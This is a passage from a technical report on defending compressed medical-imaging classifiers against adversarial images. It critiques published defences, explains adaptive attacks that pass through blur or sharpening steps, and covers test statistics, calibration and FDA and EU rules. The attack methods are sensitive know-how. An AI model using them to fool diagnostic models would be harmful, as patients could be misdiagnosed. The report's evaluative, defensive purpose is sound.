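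They trained ViT-Tiny, ViT-Small and the smallest MobileViT the same way as GreenShield-ViT, then attacked all four models with FGSM, PGD, BIM and a hybrid that takes one FGSM step before PGD. GreenShield-ViT was the most robust to every attack. They conclude that design matters more than size, but GreenShield-ViT was also the largest model, with about 43 million parameters. It has roughly twice as many parameters and MACs as ViT-Small, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of design from that of size.

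ViT-Small performed well under PGD and BIM but poorly under FGSM. Qasaimeh and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the attacks used in training. Athalye and colleagues also list this pattern as a warning sign, because PGD can reach every image that FGSM can under the same perturbation limit and should do at least as much damage. ViT-Small's PGD score is therefore probably too high, and the other models' scores may be too.

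GreenShield-ViT was tested better than most defences in the medical literature, because the attacker had access to the defended model. Qasaimeh and colleagues also tried three random starting points, adversarial images made on the unpruned ViT, and perturbation budgets up to 16/255. They argue that the defence does not mask gradients, because larger perturbations lowered accuracy more. This rules out one sign of masking, but PGD ran for only seven steps, and the tests did not include AutoAttack, C&W or a gradient-free attack. The results show that the training helps against PGD-like attacks, but not how much accuracy would remain under a stronger attack.

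### Five networks before and after training

Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, applied 10-step PGD training to five CNNs that separate harmless from malignant skin lesions. None was a ViT, although one of them, ConvNeXt, borrows parts of its design from transformers. They trained with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and tested on 660 images with a budget of 4/255, using 20 steps for PGD. Each cell shows accuracy with ordinary training, then with adversarial training.

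| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Auto-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.94% / 60.15% | 65.00% / 82.73% | 0.91% / 66.21% | 0.00% / 27.88% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.55% / 70.15% | 47.88% / 85.61% | 0.45% / 64.70% | 0.30% / 46.97% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.15% / 70.15% | 55.91% / 66.36% | 0.30% / 19.85% | 0.00% / 0.15% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.03% / 46.52% | 56.36% / 80.76% | 0.00% / 46.06% | 0.00% / 7.42% |
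| ConvNeXt | 87.73% / 82.27% | 61.67% / 81.21% | 15.15% / 78.64% | 12.73% / 73.79% |

Neethunath and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt is much easier to defend than networks designed for speed. The ConvNeXt figures are believable. After adversarial training, it classifies about 36 fewer clean images correctly but does much better under attack. Three of the other networks have a serious problem. After adversarial training, ResNet-50 classifies 60.15% of clean images correctly and 82.73% of FGSM images. In a correct evaluation, accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. EfficientNet's clean accuracy is lower than the roughly 55% it would get by calling every lesion harmless.

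One possible cause of the low scores is that every network except ConvNeXt rescales its activations with fixed constants. If those constants came only from attacked images, they would not suit clean ones. ConvNeXt uses LayerNorm, which does not need them. The scores may therefore reflect a faulty training setup as much as the architecture.

The paper calls its strongest test AutoAttack, but the settings include only two of that suite's four attacks, AutoPGD and the random-square attack. Even so, the test exposed weaknesses that PGD had missed. The trained MobileNetV2 kept 19.85% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but almost none under Auto-CE. A similar test of GreenShield-ViT would therefore be useful, since it was tested with only seven steps of PGD.

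### Cheaper adversarial training

An obvious way to reduce the compute needed for adversarial training is to take fewer attack steps. *Security in Transformer Visual Trackers* cites work on single-step training for ViTs, which needs two forward and two backward passes per update instead of 11 of each. A model trained this way may resist FGSM but still fail under PGD, so the developer should test it with a many-step attack during training. The entrants described in *Competition on robust deep learning* used three steps, or four passes of each kind, at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Swin was the most robust of the architectures they compared on photographs, though they had to stop training some of the others early.

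In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar et al. keep the pretrained ViT fixed and train about 1% as many parameters as the full model has. They report about 40% robust accuracy, which they consider competitive with training the whole model. They also found that earlier defences, when combined with prompt tuning, relied on gradient masking and failed against adaptive attacks. For ViT-Base, 1% is about 3.4 megabytes in FP32, so a clinic could keep separate versions for X-rays, skin and retina with little extra storage. Training time falls by much less than the number of trained parameters, because every attack gradient still has to pass through the whole network.

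### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to reverse gradual damage to an image, usually random noise added in many small steps. As a defence, the clinic would add enough noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then use the model to rebuild a clean image for the classifier.

In *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers*, Imam and colleagues used blur instead of noise. They trained a U-Net, a CNN that outputs an image, to restore blurred tuberculosis X-rays. They tested three versions of the cleaner in front of the ViT: one only blurred the image, one blurred it and rebuilt it in a single pass, and one blurred it and rebuilt it step by step. The attacks had a budget of 0.03.

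| Test images | No cleaning | Blur only | Rebuilt in one pass | Rebuilt in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.37% | 93.18% | 95.21% | 94.34% |
| FGSM | 55.85% | 83.85% | 66.22% | 65.63% |
| PGD | 33.18% | 85.03% | 60.89% | 60.89% |
| AutoPGD | 23.56% | 84.88% | 57.63% | 58.81% |

Blurring alone beat both rebuilt versions by about 18 points or more under every attack. The U-Net may have restored part of the attacker's pattern along with the lung detail. Blurring also suits a small clinic because it takes almost no time and needs no trained network. Imam and colleagues do not report how long the full cleaner takes. If one pass of the U-Net took as long as one pass of the ViT, rebuilding an image in 50 steps would make each diagnosis take 51 times as long.

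Cleaning the input lowered accuracy for models that already resisted the attack. A small CNN distilled from the ViT classified 87.65% of the PGD images correctly without cleaning and 78.92% after blurring. SEViT's accuracy under attack also fell. Cleaning removed useful detail from the images and helped little, since the attack had targeted the plain ViT rather than these models.

### Segmentation and sharpening on a Jetson

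Neha, Chaturvedi and Shafique (2024) clean chest X-rays with simpler tools in *S-E Pipeline*. A U-Net outlines the lungs, then the software removes everything else and applies one of three filters: local contrast enhancement (CLAHE), unsharp masking (which sharpens edges) or a filter that strengthens fine detail. They trained ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 on the processed images to recognise pneumonia, and ran the trained system on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory. This shows the pipeline fits on a small board, but they do not report its latency or power use.

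Their main result is that the pipeline reduced the effect of FGSM by 72.22% for ViT-B/32 and 86.58% for ViT-L/32. This "rate of reduction" compares how far an attack shifts the model's probabilities with and without the pipeline. If the shift falls from 0.80 to 0.22, the reduction is about 72%. With a shift of 0.22, an X-ray whose correct class had a probability of 0.90 would drop to 0.68 and still be classified correctly, but one at 0.65 would drop to 0.43 and be misclassified. The rate therefore does not measure how many patients would get the right answer. The printed formula is also faulty, because it averages the probabilities of both classes, which normally add up to one, so the average is the same before and after any attack.

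The FGSM budget was 0.001. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of a grey level, so rounding would remove the change when the image is saved. The PGD budget was one grey level. Neha and colleagues tried 48 combinations of filter, setting and segmentation for ViT-B/32 and reported the best one for each attack. The combination that reduced the effect of FGSM by 72.22% reduced that of PGD by only 5.53%. A clinic would have to choose one combination without knowing which attack to expect.

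### Attacking the cleaner together with the model

Imam and colleagues computed their attacks on the ViT without the cleaner, and Neha and colleagues describe passing already attacked images through their pipeline. An attacker who knows about the cleaning would treat the cleaning step $g$ and the classifier $f$ as one model and follow the gradient of $L(f(g(x)), y)$.

For example, suppose a blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. An attack designed for the ViT alone might change three neighbouring pixels by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03, which the blur reduces to +0.01 at the middle one. The blur weakens fine patterns like this, but an attacker who accounts for it can use a broader pattern. If all three pixels change by +0.03, the middle one still changes by +0.03 after the blur.

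Sharpening can even help the attacker. Unsharp masking subtracts a blurred copy from the image, then adds a multiple of the difference back to the image. If the multiple is 3 and the blur completely removes a fine pattern of ±0.03, sharpening amplifies that pattern to ±0.12. An attack designed for the whole pipeline could exploit this amplification.

Blurring and U-Nets have ordinary gradients, so an attacker needs no special method to attack through them. For steps without a useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, the attacker can use a smooth substitute, as with rounding in a quantized model. Rebuilding an image in many diffusion steps is harder to attack because the gradient has to pass through all of them. A tester who gives up because of this has shown only that the gradient is hard to compute, and the model may still be easy to fool.

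As with SEViT's disagreement alarm, an attacker can account for a separate detector of suspicious images when designing an attack. Qasaimeh and colleagues describe RAD-IoMT, a system whose detector was 92% to 95% accurate. If the detector errs equally often on clean images, a clinic that takes 60 images a day would have three to five false alarms daily.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the only defence here that comes with a proof. The software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer:

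$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ has standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel. If an attacker moves the image by much less than $\sigma$, the noisy copies of the altered image look almost the same as those of the original, so the vote cannot change much. If at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies get the winning answer, and $p$ is above one half, no change shorter than

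$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The software has to estimate $p$ by voting. If 100 noisy copies all get the answer that a few earlier copies suggested, then $p$ is at least 0.933, allowing for a 0.1% chance of error. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.50 = 0.375. If only 60 of the 100 agree, $p$ could be below one half, so there is no guarantee.

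A radius of 0.375 is small for an image with 150,528 inputs. Changing every input by $\varepsilon$ makes a change of length $388\,\varepsilon$, so the guarantee covers such attacks only when $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level. An attack with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ makes a change of length about 12. Taking ten times as many votes would raise the radius only to 0.62, even if they all agreed.

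The time for each diagnosis grows with the number of votes. The 8-bit Swin-Tiny in the malaria audit by Hasan and colleagues takes 103 milliseconds per image, so 100 votes take about 10 seconds. That might be acceptable for a single chest X-ray, but checking 1,000 blood cells for one patient with 100 votes per cell would take almost three hours, instead of under two minutes with one pass per cell.

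The guarantee holds for any classifier, including a quantized one, and does not depend on the attack used. But it ensures only that the answer stays the same, even if the diagnosis is wrong. It does not cover a rotated image, a new stain or a different scanner when these change the pixels by more than the radius. Clean accuracy often falls, as Neethunath and colleagues note, because the classifier must work on very noisy images. A noise standard deviation of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, enough to hide small signs of disease.

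### What each defence costs

| Defence | Extra training | Extra work per image | Clean accuracy | Evidence against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-step PGD training (ConvNeXt, skin) | About 11 times ordinary training | None | −5.5 points | Moderate: attacked directly, but one run and no ViT |
| GreenShield-ViT's training (retina) | About 20 times ordinary training | None | About −3 points | Limited: attacked directly, but with few steps |
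| Stored attack images | 10 gradients per image, once | None | Varies | Weak: a new attack may succeed |
| Blur only (tuberculosis) | None | Almost none | −3.2 points | Weak: the attack ignored the blur |
| Diffusion, one pass | Training a U-Net | One U-Net pass | −1.2 points | Weak: the attack ignored the cleaner |
| Diffusion, in steps | Training a U-Net | Many U-Net passes | −2.0 points | Weak: the attack ignored the cleaner |
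| Segmentation and sharpening | A U-Net and a retrained classifier | One U-Net pass and a filter | Not reported | Very weak: tiny changes, no robust accuracy |
| Randomized smoothing, 100 votes | Training on noisy images | About 100 passes instead of one | Often falls | Proof, but only for very small changes |

Adversarial training on a rented GPU is the best use of a small budget for a clinic with a real risk of attack and a slow computer. Pruning should come first, as in GreenShield, because halving the number of blocks also halves the computation for each attack step during training. Converting the model to 8 bits can wait until the end, when the weights no longer change.

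## Testing the installed model and deciding whether to use it

Compression, retraining and a change of processor can all alter a model's outputs. The clinic therefore has to test the exact model file it will use on the machine that will run it, with the same image-preparation software and the same cut-off for turning a score into a diagnosis.

| Step | What to run | When to reject the model |
|---|---|---|
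| 1. Hardware | The timing and memory test described earlier | Slow cases exceed the acceptable wait, or memory runs out |
| 2. Clean images | The same local images through the original and the installed model | The loss of sensitivity could exceed the limit set beforehand |
| 3. Ordinary changes | Images from another scanner or stain, and added noise | Accuracy falls clearly below that of another candidate |
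| 4. Patient groups | Separate results by age, sex, skin colour or machine | The model misses far more patients in one group |
| 5. Calibration | Predicted probabilities against confirmed diagnoses | The probabilities stay misleading after correction |
| 6. Attacks | Only the attacks that someone could plausibly carry out | It depends on how often attacks are likely |

### Preparing the test images

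The test images should come from the clinic's own patients, and the developer must not have trained or adjusted the model on them. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists questions for manufacturers that plan to update medical AI, and many of them suit a clinic's own test. For example, the FDA asks how a manufacturer avoids bias when it reuses test images. Each round of testing reveals a little about which changes raise the score on those particular images, so a clinic that expects new versions should keep some images back for later.

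The FDA also asks whether errors in the reference diagnoses tend to coincide with the model's errors. Suppose 100 patients have tuberculosis and the doctors who label the X-rays overlook ten of them. If the model misses the same ten and ten others, its sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) is 80%. Measured against the doctors' labels, however, its sensitivity would be 80 out of 90, or 89%. A laboratory test for tuberculosis gives a better reference than a second look at the same X-ray.

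Images that the software can't open should stay in the test and count as failures, because those patients need a diagnosis too.

### How many images are enough

If a model classifies a share $a$ of $n$ images correctly, the 95% interval for its true accuracy is roughly

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 96% accuracy on 700 test images, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 94.5% to 97.5%.

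The interval for sensitivity is wider because sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease. If 100 of the 700 patients have tuberculosis and the model finds 90 of them, the margin is 5.9 points. Reducing it to three points takes about 384 patients with tuberculosis, which would mean testing almost 7,700 consecutive patients in a clinic where 5% have the disease.

A faster way to test the model is to collect confirmed tuberculosis cases from the archive and add a random sample of patients without the disease. This gives valid estimates of sensitivity and of specificity, the share of patients without tuberculosis who correctly test negative. But the share of positive results that are correct will be higher than in the clinic, because tuberculosis is more common in the test set. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 96%, about 96% of positive results are correct when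 half of the patients have tuberculosis, but only 54% when 5% have it.

The formula fails near 100%. If a model finds all 30 patients with a disease, the formula gives a margin of zero, although the model could still miss some of the next 30. When a test has no misses, a better rule is that the true miss rate could be as high as $3/n$, which is 10% here.

Both calculations assume that the images are independent. A thousand blood cells from ten patients provide much less information than a thousand cells from a thousand patients, because cells on one slide share the same stain and microscope settings.

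### How much sensitivity the clinic can give up

Before seeing any results, the clinic has to choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of sensitivity it will accept. It can start by working out how many patients a given margin could affect. A clinic that takes 6,000 X-rays a year, 5% of them from patients with tuberculosis, sees 300 such patients. With a margin of three percentage points, it accepts the risk that the compressed model will miss up to nine more of them each year. Some of the nine will still get a diagnosis if a doctor also reads every X-ray. If the model's output determines who sees a doctor, they probably won't, so the margin should be smaller.

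The margin should also be small compared with the benefit of using a model. If doctors find 80% of cases alone and 86% with the original model's help, losing three points would cancel half of the improvement.

To test the compressed model, the clinic runs both versions on the same $n$ patients with the disease. Let $b$ be the number that only the original finds and $c$ the number that only the compressed model finds. The estimated loss is $d = (b-c)/n$, and the upper end of its 95% interval is

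$$U = d + \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The compressed model passes if $U$ is below the margin. Suppose that 400 patients have the disease, and that the original model detects ten whom the compressed model misses, while the compressed model detects six whom the original misses. The estimated loss is one point and $U$ is 2.96 points, so the compressed model passes with a margin of three points. With 200 patients and the same proportions ($b = 5$, $c = 3$), the estimated loss is still one point, but $U$ is 3.8 points, so the model fails. The difference is not significant by McNemar's test in either case, which is why that test could not show equivalence in the malaria audit.

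The number of patients needed depends on how often the versions disagree. If they are equally sensitive and disagree on a share $D$ of patients with the disease, a model has about an 80% chance of passing with margin $\Delta$ when

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,D}{\Delta^2}.$$

For $D = 4\%$, a three-point margin requires about 350 patients and a two-point margin about 780. A small hospital may need to pool cases with nearby hospitals. If it can't, it should state that its test can detect only large losses.

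Every new version should be compared with the original model, not just with the previous version. Otherwise, four updates could each lose two points, pass a test that allows a three-point loss, and leave the model eight points worse. In a hypothetical FDA example, a manufacturer updates a patient monitor to reduce false alarms, and the new version's sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will check that a gain in sensitivity does not reduce specificity too much, so the clinic should set a second margin for specificity.

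Compression can shift all of a model's scores without changing their order much. In that case, a new cut-off may restore the lost sensitivity. The clinic should choose the cut-off on separate images and then repeat the test on images it has not used before.

### Testing other scanners and stains

The best way to test how a scanner change affects the model is to image the same patients or slides on both machines. A pathology laboratory can easily rescan its slides, but an X-ray department can't expose patients to radiation twice just to test software. It can instead use images from a neighbouring hospital with different equipment and add simulated noise and blur no stronger than its own machines produce.

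Changes in staining are easier to simulate. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, describe a method for slides stained with haematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colours most other tissue pink. The software first converts the brightness $I$ of each colour channel into optical density:

$$OD = -\log\left(\frac{I}{255}\right).$$

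Density is proportional to the amount of stain, so the software can separate the two stains, change their strength or colour, and convert the result back into an image. Doubling the stain in a pixel of brightness 128 doubles its density and darkens it to 64. The tissue keeps its shape, so any change in the model's output comes from the change in stain.

The laboratory picks realistic staining conditions from a published library, measures its own slides, then runs the model on recoloured copies of those slides. Schoenpflug and colleagues did this with 306 models that detect a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer, using slides from 738 patients. They compared the original slides with four altered versions: weak stain, strong stain, similar colours and distinct colours.

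Across the 306 models, AUROC on the original slides ranged from 0.769 to 0.911, and the gap between a model's best and worst staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate models tended to be slightly more stable, but the relationship was weak (the paper gives the correlation as −0.22 in one place and −0.28 in another). Only ten models had both an AUROC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. A laboratory that picked its model by accuracy alone could therefore choose one that is unusually sensitive to stain.

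The largest drop, 7.78 points, occurred when the two stains had similar colours. Strong staining gave 127 models their highest AUROC but lowered it for others. In the reference library, the strength of haematoxylin depended more on the staining method, while the difference between the two colours depended more on the scanner. A laboratory should therefore repeat the test after changing its staining method or scanner.

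### When a patient group is too small to judge

An average score can hide poor results for one group, and a separate score for a very small group can also mislead. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) describes a small MobileViT-based model trained to detect COVID-19 on chest scans from four hospitals. The best version had F1 scores of 0.920, 0.955 and 0.977 at three hospitals and 0.489 at the fourth.

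The fourth hospital's score of 0.489 was low because its test set contained 45 patients without COVID-19 and none with it. The score averages the results for the two classes, and the COVID-19 result was zero because there were no cases to find, so the highest possible score was 0.5. A score of 0.489 corresponds to 43 correct answers out of 45. The test could not measure the model's sensitivity at that hospital.

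In a second task, the training set included only five women with squamous cell lung cancer. Johnny and colleagues present a method that gives more weight to groups with poor results, and the best setting raised this group's F1 score. But the score varied between 0.32 and 0.64 when they changed a single training setting, so the choice of setting needs to be confirmed on new patients.

A clinic should report the number of patients beside each group's result. If the model detects a disease in 18 of 20 children who have it, its sensitivity in children could be from about 70% to 97%. The clinic can still install the model for adults and have a doctor read every child's image until more cases are available.

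### Whether 90% means 90%

A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% probability of disease have it. To check this, the clinic groups test images with similar probabilities and counts the confirmed cases in each group. If 200 images have an average probability of 90% but only 150 of the patients have the disease, the model's estimates for that group are 15 percentage points too high. The margin of error for a group of this size is about six points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

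A model that was well calibrated during development can give probabilities that are too high in a clinic where the disease is rarer. Suppose half of the training patients had tuberculosis, but only 5% of the clinic's patients do. A predicted probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 5/95 corrects for the lower rate and gives about 0.47 to 1, or a probability of 32%. The correction assumes that tuberculosis looks the same in both groups of patients, so the clinic should check the corrected probabilities on local images from a normal mix of patients.

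Calibration needs a separate check after compression and after a change of scanner or stain. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured only AUROC and recommend testing the scores themselves in future work. If the clinic uses only yes-or-no answers, the position of the cut-off matters more than the accuracy of the probabilities.

### Choosing attacks and spotting a failed test

The attack test should match what an attacker could actually do.

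| Situation | What the attacker may have | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Another practice sends in images | Control of the files and a copy of the public original | PGD on the original, then the altered images on the installed model |
| Someone has copied the clinic's model | All weights and knowledge of the defences | An adaptive attack on the complete installed version |
| Someone can reach the camera | Access to the lens | A printed patch, photographed by the camera |
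| The clinic takes and reads its own images | No access unless someone breaks in | Protect the files first; attack tests are less urgent |

The altered images need to go through the same steps as real ones, including saving, compression and resizing. Testing 200 images is enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model classifies half of them correctly, the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

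Several results suggest a fault in the test, and each has a practical remedy.

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM does more damage than PGD | Badly chosen PGD steps or masked gradients | More steps, smaller steps, several starting points and rescaled scores |
| Accuracy survives an unlimited budget | The attack is not working | Fix the attack before reporting any result |
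| A larger budget does no further damage | The attack ignores part of the defence | Include every classifier and cleaning step in the loss |
| Transferred images do more damage than a direct attack | Poor gradients from the installed model | A smooth substitute for rounding, plus an attack without gradients |
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images | An error in training, labels or image preparation | Run unaltered images through the attack software |
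| A tiny budget has no effect | Saving the file erased the changes | Compare the pixel values before and after saving |

Testing with an unlimited attack budget is a useful check because the correct result is known in advance. An attacker who may change every pixel by any amount can turn an X-ray with tuberculosis into a normal one, and vice versa, so accuracy should fall to zero for any model that can give both answers.

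### How common attacks must be to justify a defence

A defence that lowers clean accuracy harms some patients every day and helps only when someone attacks. Let $p$ be the share of images that an attacker has altered. Without the defence, the model has clean accuracy $C_0$ and robust accuracy $R_0$. With the defence, it has $C_1$ and $R_1$. The overall accuracies are

$$(1-p)C_0 + pR_0 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-p)C_1 + pR_1.$$

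Setting them equal gives $(1-p)(C_0-C_1) = p(R_1-R_0)$, and solving for $p$ gives the break-even attack rate:

$$p = \frac{C_0-C_1}{(C_0-C_1)+(R_1-R_0)}.$$

The defence improves overall accuracy only if the share of images that are attacked is greater than L / (L + G), where L is the accuracy lost on clean images and G is the accuracy gained on attacked images.

The table applies the formula to the two ensembles from the earlier section, using their results under PGD at a budget of 0.03. SEViT-CNN here is the version with three added classifiers and no training on attacked images.

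| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEViT, retinal photographs | 12.02 points | 77.64 points | 13.4% |
| SEViT-CNN, tuberculosis X-rays | 0.15 points | 52.60 points | 0.3% |

For a clinic that reads 60 images a day, SEViT would be worth using on retinal photographs only if attackers altered about eight of them every day. SEViT-CNN would be worth using on X-rays if attackers altered about one every six days.

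The second estimate is very uncertain because 0.15 points corresponds to one image in a test set of about 690. If the true loss were one point, the break-even attack rate would be 1.9%. If there were no loss, any attack rate above zero would justify the defence.

The gain in robust accuracy is also uncertain, because the attacks targeted the plain ViT. If an attacker who targeted the whole ensemble cut SEViT's accuracy on retinal photographs to 10%, the gain over the undefended model would be only ten points and the break-even attack rate would rise to 55%. If the defence did not improve accuracy against that attacker, no attack rate would justify losing clean accuracy.

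The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that missing eye disease is five times as harmful as a false alarm. If SEViT's extra errors on clean photographs are all missed cases, and the attacks it stops would all have caused false alarms, the loss counts as 60.1 points instead of 12.02, and the break-even rate rises to 44%. If instead the extra errors are all false alarms and the attacks would all have caused missed cases, the rate falls to 3%. A clinic should therefore count missed cases and false alarms separately before using the formula.

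### From test results to a decision

The clinic first drops every candidate that fails the hardware test or the sensitivity limit. A model that misses too many ordinary patients is unsuitable however often attacks occur. SEViT's 12-point loss on retinal photographs would probably rule it out at this step, before the clinic needs to estimate the attack rate. The clinic then compares the remaining models on ordinary image changes and on their weakest patient group, and chooses the cheapest if the differences are within the margin of error.

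Next, the clinic should ask whether it could stop the likely attacks without changing the model. Checking each image's digital fingerprint does not reduce clean accuracy. If attackers would alter 2% of the images and the check catches nine out of ten, the remaining attack rate is 0.2%, which is below even SEViT-CNN's break-even rate. Separate user accounts and an encrypted disk make it harder to alter files or copy the weights. Limiting how many images one sender can submit per hour slows down black-box attacks, which may need thousands of attempts.

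None of these measures stops a dishonest sender who controls the camera. An insurer or hospital that receives images from such senders can repeat a random sample of the examinations itself. A defended model makes sense if dishonest senders remain a real risk after these checks and the model passes the same sensitivity test as any other candidate.

### When compression needs a regulator's approval

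A clinic that buys an authorised product can't assume that the authorisation covers a compressed copy. In the United States, compression falls under the general rules for software changes. FDA's final guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), covers devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires substantial equivalence to an existing device. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if it makes a major change to the intended use.

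Applied to the methods in this report, FDA's criteria suggest the following:

| Change | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| New runtime, same weights and precision | Often only internal records, if the change is simple and the answers stay the same |
| New processor or board | Depends on how much software changes and how performance is affected |
| Conversion to INT8 | Uncertain; the manufacturer must assess the risk of new diagnostic errors |
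| Heavy pruning or a distilled student | New clearance is likely, because the core algorithm changes substantially |
| Adversarial training | Does not qualify as a pure security update, because it also changes clean predictions |
| Return to the cleared version | Usually only internal records |

If the manufacturer concludes from its risk assessment that a change to a cleared model could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, FDA requires a new submission even when routine testing produces no unexpected results. The manufacturer must also compare the new version with the last cleared one, so several small changes can together require a submission.

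With a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions. The manufacturer describes future changes, the tests they must pass and the limits for passing, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. In FDA's example, a manufacturer can move skin-lesion software to new smartphones without a new submission if the plan covers this change, the cameras meet the stated minimum and performance is statistically equivalent to the baseline. By analogy, a plan could let the manufacturer release an INT8 version for a named board, but only if that version passed the agreed test. FDA first issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that it issued the current edition on 18 August 2025.

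Separate rules cover evidence on cybersecurity. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling security weaknesses and a list of software components. In January 2025, FDA published more specific recommendations for AI devices, including advice on inputs altered to deceive a model. Chen (2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026. FDA guidance is not binding, so none of this requires every medical model to reach a fixed robustness score.

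The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to validate their software and state the minimum hardware and security measures it needs. Anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a hospital that prunes a supplier's model could become responsible for the pruned model. A manufacturer may also need approval for a compressed version, depending on the device's risk class and certificate, and should check with the independent body that issued the certificate.

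The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure, and manufacturers must address threats such as adversarial examples where appropriate. As with FDA's plans, a change that the manufacturer foresaw in the first assessment may not need a new one. As of October 2026, the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to medical devices.

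Clinics elsewhere must follow their own country's rules, and approval in the United States or Europe may not be enough. The safest course everywhere is to ask the supplier for a compressed version that it has tested and, where necessary, had authorised, instead of converting the file locally.

### Monitoring the model and going back to an earlier version

A clinic can check for technical faults by running the model on a fixed set of about 100 images on the day of installation, storing the scores, and repeating the run every week and after every software update. The scores should stay practically identical on the same machine with the same software. A change suggests a problem with the model file, the runtime or the image preparation, since the images are the same.

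Changes in the patients or equipment need a different check, which is to count the images the model flags each week. If it normally flags 10% of 420 images a week, the expected count is 42, and the count will almost always fall between 24 and 60 if nothing has changed. A count outside that range is a reason to investigate, though the cause may be an outbreak rather than a fault. Pathology laboratories can also track the strength and colour of their stains, as Schoenpflug and colleagues recommend, and rescan or restain slides that fall outside the range the laboratory tested.

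Neither check finds patients whom the model wrongly clears, so a doctor has to read a random sample of the images it called negative. If the doctor finds no missed case in 300 of them, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the model's negative results are wrong.

The clinic should decide in advance what will make it withdraw a version, such as a failed run of the fixed image set or a cluster of missed diagnoses. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version, and how they will track misdiagnoses that are not serious enough to count as adverse events. To return to an earlier version, the clinic must keep the old model file and its matching runtime, image preparation and cut-off. Staff should practise the switch once before they need it. A spare device with the previous version installed lets them switch without an IT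 department.

Each stored result should include the version of the model that produced it. If a version turns out to be faulty, staff can then find every patient whose image it processed and have those images read again. Returning to the earlier version solves the problem only if the update caused it. If a new scanner caused it, the earlier version may do no better on the unfamiliar images, so doctors should read them without the model until the clinic has tested it on that scanner.
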